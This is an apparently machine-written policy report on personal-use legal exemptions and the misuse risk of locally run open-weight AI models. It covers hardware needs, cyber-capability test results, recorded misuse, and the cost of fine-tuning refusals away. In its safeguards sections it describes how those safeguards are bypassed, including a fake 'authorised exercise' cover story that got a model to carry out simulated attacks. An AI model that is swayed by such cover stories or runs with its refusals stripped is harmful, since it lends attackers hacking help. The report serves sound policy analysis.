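# Personal use exemptions and the misuse risk of locally run open-weight models

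## Personal use exemptions and locally run models: the basic ideas

A personal use exemption is a rule that frees people from legal duties when they act for private, non-professional purposes. Many laws contain one. European data protection law does not apply to a family's address book, and US federal law lets people make guns for their own use without the licence that manufacturers need. The European Union's AI Act, its main statute on artificial intelligence, also exempts people who use AI systems privately.

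Private individuals can now download and keep capable AI models. In *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, the technology writer Cale Hunt (2026) reports setting one up on a laptop in October 2026 in about five minutes, and being glad to stop worrying about usage limits, subscriptions and sending chats to the cloud. A model set up this way runs without an internet connection or an account, so no company reads the prompts, refuses requests or cuts off the user. Someone who wanted help with a fraud or a weapon could set up a model the same way. Where the law exempts private use, that person would have no obligations to a regulator for running the model, at least until they broke another law.

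How much control a regulator loses by exempting that person depends partly on the law and partly on the technology. If no authority could see what happens on the laptop anyway, removing the exemption would restore little of that control, and most of the loss would come from the model's release.

### Weights, hosts and safeguards

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The training process sets these weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model and change it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong because the developer tends to keep the training data and code private.

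The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists, in order, the degrees of access between a secret model and a downloadable one. A developer can let people use the model only through an app, let their software send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These are all forms of hosted use, in which the weights stay on the company's machines and the company can monitor its users, refuse them and cut them off. Once the weights are out, local use becomes possible, meaning that people can run the model on hardware they control without an outside company monitoring them.

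Safeguards against harmful use come in two kinds, and running a model locally weakens both. Hosts put some around the model, such as a software filter that screens prompts and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable. Developers train other safeguards into the weights, so that the model itself refuses certain requests. The downloaded model keeps these safeguards, but a user can fine-tune the refusals away, and according to Casper and colleagues people have already made thousands of open-weight text models for that purpose. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at most make the work burdensome. Tse and colleagues point out that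 one person can alter a model and pass the copy to many others, who then don't have to do that work themselves.

A host can also reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that outside testers found excessively flattering and likely to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

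In *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*, James (2026) explains to ordinary buyers how a computer's power limits which models it can run. The largest open-weight models need computing power and skill that few households have.

Running a model without a company overseeing its use has benefits as well as drawbacks. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of the policy problems of local use, gives the example of lawyers, who risk exposing a client's confidences when a cloud service logs their prompts. Hospitals have similar worries about patients' records. Local models also work without a connection, and they free people from a provider that might raise its prices or refuse legitimate political and educational questions. These benefits arise because nobody is watching, which also makes misuse hard to police. Sokhansanj complains that most AI policy assumes models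 run in large, visible data centres.

### Four legal forms

Laws leave private people alone in at least four ways, and the differences matter later, when one asks what a legislature could take back.

The most sweeping kind of exemption is an exclusion from the law's scope. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has one, usually called the household exemption. Under Recital 18, *Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, the regulation does not apply when an individual handles personal data in a purely personal or household activity, so none of its duties apply either. Regulators may still keep some powers. *Home is where the heart is* (Van de Sloot, 2023), a history of the household exemption, records that under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, some countries exempted private people from the data protection principles but kept the regulator's power to investigate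 them. An exclusion also applies only to the law that contains it, so a person exempt from the GDPR can still be sued or prosecuted under other laws. The AI Act's exclusion, in its chapter on *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the obligations of private users.

A legislature can instead regulate the activity but require a licence only from those who do it as a business, as American federal firearms law does. Hobbyists are still subject to the general prohibitions, such as those on who may have a gun, but not to the inspections and record-keeping that come with a licence.

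A quantity or strength threshold exempts anyone below the line, whatever their occupation or motive. EU law, for example, lets members of the public buy weak concentrations of several explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be turned into explosives. Van de Sloot considers a similar approach for data protection, in which legislators could delete the household exemption and relieve anyone who handles a minimal amount of non-sensitive data of obligations. For AI, the obvious measure is model size. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined models of concern partly by size, at "tens of billions" of weights or more. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report under that order by NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, treated models below ten billion weights as outside the definition. But size is a poor and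 worsening guide to ability, because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one. Sokhansanj describes how this brings much of the large model's performance to machines that people have at home.

Finally, constitutional protection of the home limits what any of these statutes may do. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person merely for having obscene material in his own home. In Europe, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence, although it allows interference that has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as preventing crime. Legislatures cannot remove a constitutional right by ordinary vote, as they can repeal a scope exclusion or lower a threshold, and a rule that applied inside the home would have to survive court review.

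### Who, why, where and with what effect

Any personal use exemption needs a way to distinguish private use from other use. Legislators and courts have used four tests, which consider who acts, for what purpose, in what place, and with what effect on others. A diary kept in a desk drawer is private under all four, but in other cases the tests often conflict. The household exemption has a long record of such conflicts.

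The European Commission's first draft, in 1990, based the exemption on private purposes. Parliament replaced "purposes" with "activities" without giving a reason; van de Sloot suspects that activities seemed easier to judge from outside. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice later made much the same point in the case of Mr Ryneš, who had put up a camera at his house after repeated attacks by strangers. Ryneš was a private person with a private purpose, and his recordings helped to identify the attackers, but he lost the exemption because the camera also filmed public space. In the earlier case of Mrs Lindqvist, a parish volunteer who had put information about other people on a web page without seeking any gain, the deciding factor was the effect on others, because an indefinite number of people could read the page. Van Alsenoy (2016), in *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection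 law*, concludes from this that merely tweeting "at" somebody can be enough to bring a person under the law.

Regulators have tended to combine the tests. Ireland's data protection authority, in *What is the household exemption?*, requires both that the purpose be personal or recreational and that the data stay out of public view. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities jointly proposed five factors, none of them decisive: how many people the data reach, whether they concern strangers, whether the scale suggests professional work, whether several people act together in an organised way, and whether anyone might suffer harm. Such a list helps regulators judge individual cases fairly, but it is not much use to a person who wants to know beforehand whether the law applies to him.

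The tests can give conflicting results for AI misuse. Van de Sloot imagines a man who uses private photographs of his former girlfriend to produce a deepfake, a synthetic video in which she appears to perform sexual acts. He publishes nothing, but he tells friends, and she hears of it. He is a private person acting at home for private reasons, so he passes three of the tests for exemption, and the GDPR does not cover the making or keeping of the video. Only the effect on her counts against him. The purpose test is especially weak against malice, because a grudge is also a private purpose and outsiders cannot verify purpose anyway. Effects usually become visible only after the harm, so an authority could hope to check only the user's identity and the place of use in advance.

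A private person might rent a computer in a data centre, load an open-weight model onto it and work on a project of her own. NTIA mentions a rented cloud service and a local machine as the two ways of running downloaded weights. Her use is not local, because somebody else owns the hardware. It also differs from ordinary hosted use, because the cloud company supplies the machine but not the model, and she decides which filters to run, if any. She would qualify for an exemption based on who the user is and what the use is for, but not for one that requires use at home. The effect on others is the same as if she had run the model on her own laptop.

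The choice of test matters in practice because the cloud company typically knows who pays and can switch the machine off, even if it never looks at a prompt. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A rule that exempts a cloud user because her purpose is personal therefore removes duties that somebody could have enforced.

A legislature can exempt the customer without exempting the company. The GDPR's recital keeps its duties in force for those who provide the means for private processing. Van de Sloot describes a gap this leaves. Most duties in the GDPR fall on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. When a cloud company merely stores data for an exempt citizen, there is legally no controller, so the company has a duty to report security breaches but no controller to report them to. Anyone drafting an AI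 rule for cloud companies with exempt customers would have to avoid the same gap.

### Why laws exempt private life

Respect for private life is the most familiar reason for personal use exemptions. The Commission regarded household activities as falling under Article 8, and it would have been odd for a law that protects privacy to intrude on it. The argument applies almost as well to local AI, because what people type into a model at home can be as intimate as a diary, and checking how they use the model would mean reading what they typed.

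A later argument for personal use exemptions is that rules on individuals are hard to enforce. When the data protection authorities considered in 2013 whether to apply their rules to everyone, they doubted that policing individuals' affairs would be practical at all. Van de Sloot notes that these authorities are already short of staff and money. If they had enough of both, he thinks, the state would observe its citizens' private dealings in detail, which might be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. This is a strong argument against inspecting homes, but a much weaker one against imposing a duty on a cloud company or a developer. It does not count against punishing a person whose crime has come to light in some other way.

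The remaining reason is that private activity does little harm. The Commission expected that an "invasion of privacy was unlikely to occur" when people used data for private purposes only, which was reasonable when the data were diaries and address lists. Jackson writes in *All Quiet on the Domestic Front*, a thesis on the household exemption and social media, that the exemption was inconsequential in 1995 but has since become central to the debate. Private individuals now hold sensitive material about others and can send it around the world instantly. Van de Sloot concludes that the argument from small harm is now much weaker. He thinks the same of the argument from privacy, because home and public life are no longer so clearly separate. He acknowledges, however, that a deepfake its maker never shares might be compared to a fantasy or an explicit drawing.

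The small-harm argument rests on the assumption that one person at home can do only limited damage. For most of history, that person's own knowledge, time and equipment set the limit. A capable model can supply some of the knowledge and do some of the work, so the assumption needs checking against evidence. The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. A model that only repeats what a library or search engine offers adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases, each tolerable compared with the previous model, can add up to a large one.

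## What a private person can run, and what misuse has been recorded

How much harm one person at home can do with a model depends first on which models will run there, and that is mostly a matter of memory. A computer must hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The space they need follows from the number of weights, which developers call parameters, and the number of bits that store each one. Eight bits make a byte, so:

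memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation shrinks them by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, and a billion weights take up half a gigabyte instead of two. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the loss is greater with fewer bits.

| Parameters | A model of about this size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
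|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | Qwen3 30B | 60 GB | 15 GB | A gaming card |
| 320 billion | GLM-5.3 Flash | 640 GB | 160 GB | An expensive workstation |
| 744 billion | GLM-5.3 | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | A rented server, or just about the largest workstation |
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Rented servers only |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, so it can hold a 15 GB model and the text the model is working on. A 160 GB model needs something like the 512 GB Mac Studio, which Apple advertises for local AI. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German trade article, prices that machine at a little over €10,000. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, 2026) and is far too large to run at home.

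GLM-5.3, the largest model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, is a borderline case. Its published files contain about 753 billion weights, slightly more than the figure in the table. KIberblick lists the downloadable quantised versions, and the two labelled 4-bit take up 365 GB and 467 GB. By the formula, the larger one averages almost 5 bits per weight, because the people who prepare such files keep some weights at higher precision. The smallest version, labelled 1-bit, averages 2.3 bits per weight, takes up 217 GB and is noticeably worse. The Mac Studio could only just load the 467 GB file. KIberblick still considers the model practical only for hosting firms and companies with their own clusters, and the Dutch blogger Jeroen Vonk agrees that it needs data-centre hardware (Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*).

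A workstation can cope with models this large because developers now build them as mixtures of experts. The weights in such a model are divided into groups called experts, and the model uses only a few groups for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its weights for any one token. This saves time but not memory, because the computer has to keep every expert ready in case the next token needs it. At 4 bits per weight, the computer reads about 20 GB of weights per token instead of 376 GB. If its memory delivers 800 GB a second, it can produce at most 40 tokens a second, compared with two for a model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token.

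### How far behind the frontier

Memory size is a poor guide to what a model can do, because small models keep improving. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a single RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, for example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B scored 71 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75 percent for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Qwen3 scored one point higher than o1 on a broader index of several tests.

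Epoch AI added that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. This matters for misuse because fraud and hacking require a model to handle messy tasks it wasn't tuned for.

The estimate is also old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes no newer estimate for consumer hardware among its entries through October 2026. If the same lag still held, a model running on a gaming card in December 2026 would match the best models of some point between December 2025 and June 2026. That is uncertain, because the lag could have grown if recent gains depend on model size. The estimate also didn't cover hacking skill.

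The gap to the frontier is smaller for open-weight models when size is not limited to what a gaming card can run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Its October estimate for cyber skills alone was six to seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate a lag of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading open-weight model. These lags show how soon a model of a given standard can be downloaded. Anyone who wants that standard on a gaming card has to wait longer, until a much smaller model catches up, or rent a server to run the larger one.

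### What the cyber tests found

Public bodies have tested open-weight models for hacking more openly than for any other dangerous skill. Much of this testing concerns exploits, code that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner does not want.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, downloaded GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 and ran it on its own cloud servers. Its main cyber test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the testers give the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model builds the most powerful exploit it can. The test has 16 milestones, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports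 that GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 percent of the milestones. Two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reached 38.1 and 40.7 percent, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, reached 57.2 percent.

GLM-5.2 also solved 39.3 percent of 285 hacking puzzles, while the three closed models solved between 48 and 71 percent. Based on its cyber tests as a whole, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

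The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest could be solved by a data analyst, and the hardest required ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11, no further than a closed model almost seven months older. AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and partly because a model may stall from poor long-term planning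 rather than a lack of hacking skill.

In July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records no case of arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it in 20 on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts; the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no human defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The security company Irregular also found, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive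 Security Benchmarks*, that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, though it had no verified success on the company's hardest set.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cyber ability grew faster than expected during training and that it uses the same base as GLM-5.2. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of security checks, then published them on 28 August. CAISI and Anthropic each tested the model and published results that look very different.

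*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis, places the model close to Mythos Preview. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test on 100 open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of 4 percent and Mythos Preview of 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Differences this small could easily be chance. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but clearly behind the leading US models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 percent on ExploitBench, where the best US result was 100 percent, and 9.4 percent on a related test, ExploitGym, where the best US result was 44.4 percent.

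Most of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Anthropic counted every attempt and gave credit only for complete exploits, which produced 50 successes out of 410, or 12 percent. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 12 percent of the time would succeed at least once in three tries about 32 percent of the time. Partial credit raises the figure further.

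Anthropic and CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with different rivals. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which dates from April, whereas CAISI used the best American result it had. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on its combined measure, which matches the gap between April and August. The two findings are therefore reasonably consistent, although Epoch AI estimated that the same model was six to seven months behind. Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells access to closed models and has a commercial interest in open ones being seen as dangerous. That is less of a worry here because CAISI's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's finding.

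Scores like these don't show how much a person has to contribute. In one of Anthropic's trials that Vonk describes, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. In another trial, GLM-5.3 Flash, the 320-billion-parameter model, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. This cost $20.40 at the developer's prices. The second trial matters more for private use because a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 Flash fits on a workstation that an individual can buy. But a professional security researcher ran the trial, and knew what to ask for and could tell whether the result was good.

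Browser makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported at the end of October that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

None of the institutes' results came from a home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, rounded to 8 bits, on data-centre chips and reproduced two of the developer's scores to check that the rounding had not significantly reduced performance. Someone who compresses a large model to 4 bits or fewer may get a model that is worse at hacking than the one CAISI tested. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models in its own tests, because it did not try to maximise their performance.

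### Misuse on record

These tests show what the models could do for an attacker. The evidence on whether private people have actually used local models to do harm varies greatly by type of crime.

Sexual images of children are the type of misuse most clearly connected to local use. Image models can be small. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely copied open-weight model, have about a billion weights, which take up 2 GB at 16 bits. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces abuse imagery, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then produce images offline, where nobody could detect them. American prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg made such images with Stable Diffusion, in a case that began after Instagram reported his account. So there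 is good evidence that offenders use downloadable image models to make these images. The forum count cannot establish how many of the images in circulation were made on private computers, because an image does not normally show which machine made it.

There is plenty of evidence of AI-assisted fraud, but it shows little about where the models ran. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-assisted scams as well documented, but notes that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. In an often cited case from early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Accounts published at the time did not identify the software that produced the faces and voices, which could have been a local model or a commercial service. Much fraud needs only fluent text, which a model running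 on a gaming graphics card can easily write.

In a few cybercrime cases, the kind of model used is at least partly known. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentions that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. This does not show that the attackers used a local model, because an agent is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model in a data centre just as well. It is also unclear whether the attackers were private individuals.

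A case from August 2025 more clearly involved a local model, but it was not a crime. The security company ESET found PromptLock, a ransomware program that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts as it ran. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their experimental prototype. It showed that criminals could build such a program, but nobody had yet used it in an attack.

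*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays an argument that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made on 6 October that the case for banning open models was weaker because, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. After a wave of critical software flaws later that month, which people named "Black October", Lambert reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the most likely explanation was that work on finding and patching flaws had sped up behind the scenes, with more people and money going into it. A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and a list of flaws doesn't show which model, if any, found them or where it ran.

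There is no comparable public case of a biological attack that used a local model. The available evidence is about models' answers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it states that the benchmark measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would have scored well. A person who got a correct answer would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. But the possible harm is much greater than from the other types of misuse, so the lack of recorded cases so far is not very reassuring.

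### Why local misuse is undercounted

Companies that host models can find misuse in their own records, but nobody holds such records for a model run on a private computer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic discovered this by noticing suspicious activity and investigating the accounts involved.

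An investigator therefore has to start from the harm and work backwards. A scam email or a network intrusion normally carries no mark that identifies the model behind it. Police might find the weights if they catch the offender, seize his computer and look for them, but the charges may still not mention them. If the model only helped with planning, the crime itself may show no trace of it. Cases can go unrecorded at each of these steps. Some misuse of hosted models also goes unrecorded, but the host has an earlier chance to notice it.

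Offenders may also move towards models that nobody monitors. The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on closed models, where dedicated teams will watch and block them (Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*). If he is right, the public record is most complete for the models that careful criminals avoid. The group that Anthropic caught was well resourced and still used a closed model, presumably because closed models are better. As the gap in ability narrows, such attackers will have less reason to risk being detected.

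An empty public record is weak evidence that no crimes happened if few cases ever become public. Suppose that 50 people have used a local model for a serious crime, and that each case has a 1 percent chance of becoming public with the model identified. The chance that no case is public is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 percent, so an observer who finds nothing can hardly tell 50 crimes from none. If each case had a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of an empty record would fall to about 1 in 70,000, and finding nothing would be strong evidence that the 50 crimes had not happened. Nobody knows the real percentage, but it is probably higher for abuse imagery, where police routinely examine computers, than for fraud or hacking, where they often never find the offender.

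Because misuse is hard to detect, Lambert's observation in early October could not establish that GLM-5.3 was harmless. A month was also a short time for attackers to learn to use the model and for investigators to trace them. But the difficulty of detection is not evidence of hidden crime, since no observation could correct someone who treats every missing case as proof of secrecy.

Total harm can be more informative than attributed cases, because large effects are hard to miss even when their cause is unknown. If local models had made successful break-ins ten times more common, insurers and incident responders would notice. Saxe similarly argues that AI able to support scams and other social engineering has been widely available for a few years without radically changing how attackers operate. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot rule out a moderate one,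 because a rise of a few percent would be indistinguishable from changes due to other causes of crime. Saxe also made his argument in July 2026, before GLM-5.3.

### Marginal risk

Even proof that someone misused a local model would not show how much the model contributed. A fraudster who writes his emails with a local model might otherwise have used a hosted one or written them by hand. Any estimate of marginal risk therefore depends on which alternative one assumes he had.

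Saxe says that a capable, well-funded hacking team can already get into any organisation it wants by traditional means. A local model mostly saves such a team time and wages. It could make more difference to a moderately skilled person, who can now try things that used to need an expert. Published tests don't measure that difference well, because most of them either let the model work alone or give it to a professional. A better test would give ordinary people the same task with and without the model and compare the results.

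An attacker could also use a hosted model. KIberblick remarks that anyone who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could also have afforded $20 for access through a company, so the release lowers the barrier less than the headlines suggest. The article also acknowledges the main weakness in this argument, that a self-hosted model has no provider that can lock the user out. The comparison holds only if the company would have served the attacker. It probably would have supplied text for an ordinary scam, since the request looks like one for any business letter. Most companies would refuse to generate abuse imagery and many would report the attacker, so a local image model adds a great deal to what the attacker can do.

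The alternatives also change with time, so once GLM-5.3 is available, the marginal risk of the next model of similar ability is close to zero, whoever releases it. Before August 2026 the comparison was with GLM-5.2, which had failed every task in Anthropic's test on open-source programs. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, which seems right compared with what anyone could download in July. The best closed models already had these capabilities, but the release made them available to people whom the companies had kept out. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to fix flaws before attackers have the same ability without the same safeguards. On that view, the added risk depends on how much defenders have fixed by the time the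 weights are released.

Defenders also benefit from local models, and an estimate of misuse risk that leaves this out will be too high. Axios reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight models are published, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. These benefits are specific to cyber security, where the same discovery can be used to repair a system or break into it. A model that produces abuse images has no similar defensive use, and the ability to write more convincing letters does little to help fraud victims.

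## How well safeguards survive once weights are released

Whether a local model will help with a crime depends on its safeguards as well as its ability. A person who downloads a model does not have to install a filter, so the only safeguards sure to come with it are the refusals the developer trained into the weights. But anyone who has the weights can change any part of them.

Removing a model's refusals is much easier than giving it knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn from an enormous body of text. Developers usually train refusals afterwards, on far less material, and this mostly changes which questions the model will answer while leaving its knowledge in place. A modest further change to the weights can therefore undo the refusals without making the model much less capable.

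Safeguards on hosted models fail too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that attackers writing prompts to bypass a leading model's safeguards succeed about half the time when given ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7 percent of the time, so a typical attacker would leave several failures in the host's records. The host could then investigate the account and repair the weakness for all users at once. On a private computer, nobody else sees the failures, and a trick that works on one copy of the weights will keep working.

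### What removal costs

In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish made some of the first measurements on Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released that year. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter chat version for less than $200 on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The altered model refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests in two tests and did about as well as the original on general tests of ability.

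Llama 2 was too weak to be much use to a serious attacker, so the result mattered mainly as a warning. GLM-5.3 is ten times larger and can build working attacks on browsers. Anthropic removed the model's refusals for an analysis it published in September 2026. According to Vonk, this took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. It cut the refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent, without lowering the model's score on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200, which suggests that most of its own spending went on working out the method.

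These figures give little evidence that developers made removal harder in those three years. The Llama 2 work cost just under $3 per billion weights. Anthropic's work cost about $6 per billion, though it estimates that an experienced team would spend $1.60. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different methods and the price of computing changed in between. The estimated total of $1,200 for an experienced team is small next to the €10,000 or more for a workstation that can only just hold the model. Expertise is probably the greater obstacle, since the $4,400 Anthropic spent covered computing time but not the specialists who used it.

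A user may not need to alter the weights to get around a model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways of getting GLM-5.3 to carry out attacks in a simulated world, with 50 trials of each variant. A cover story that the model was taking part in an authorised exercise worked 64 percent of the time. A second method, which used a control over the model's output that everyone who runs a model has but a host can withhold, worked 92 percent of the time. A version with altered weights carried out the simulated attacks every time, though it still refused a few requests in a separate test of clearly harmful ones. The cover story failed against Claude, and Anthropic's service does not allow customers to use the other two methods.

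Anthropic described GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", although Z.ai had spent two weeks on checks before publication. Vonk sees no contradiction, because anyone could remove whatever safeguards Z.ai had added. The model did refuse people who asked outright for help attacking a critical system. Those refusals offer some protection against impulsive or careless users, but almost none against someone prepared to lie to the model.

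People can also remove safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, acknowledge that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home to write in her own dialect may find that it also answers dangerous questions. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after developers had fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A law against merely having a model with weakened safeguards would therefore apply to some people who had never tried to weaken them.

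### Models that refuse little to begin with

Users have no safeguard to remove if the released model already complies with their request. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in dual-use biology, which covers knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

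CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits but blocked some sensitive biological questions. This is compatible with SaferAI's zero, which applies only to SaferAI's own tasks. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to manipulate through prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. That matters less than it would for a hosted model because, as NIST notes, people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards however well these resist prompts.

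The low refusal rate for hacking may be partly deliberate. Someone who asks for an exploit for a known flaw could be a criminal or the person responsible for fixing it, and their requests often look the same. Hugging Face ran into this problem when American models refused to help it deal with a break-in at the company. A host can reduce the problem by vetting its customers and giving defenders more freedom. A developer who publishes weights has to choose one level of strictness for everyone, and a strict setting mainly hinders people who don't alter the model.

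Before Anthropic altered it, GLM-5.3 refused over 90 percent of Anthropic's harmful requests, while the earlier version refused none of SaferAI's tasks. These results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic chose clearly harmful requests and some of SaferAI's tasks could have had a legitimate purpose. Nobody has published a comparison of the two models on the same requests, so it is unclear how much Z.ai tightened the safeguards between versions.

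### Altered copies in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can use one that somebody else has altered. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses of such models, examined more than 700,000 language models on the main public site for sharing them. It found 11,598 "uncensored" models, which lack the usual refusals. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The site had flagged only about one in six of the 11,598 as unsuitable for some audiences.

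The study reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 180 million in total. This greatly overstates the use of altered models. The most popular entry, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral. A base model has gone through pretraining but not the later training in refusals, so it had no refusal training to remove. The tenth most popular entry has 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten account for at least 43 million, nearly a quarter of the total. A typical altered model must have far fewer than 15,000. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, since one person or automated program can download the same file many times.

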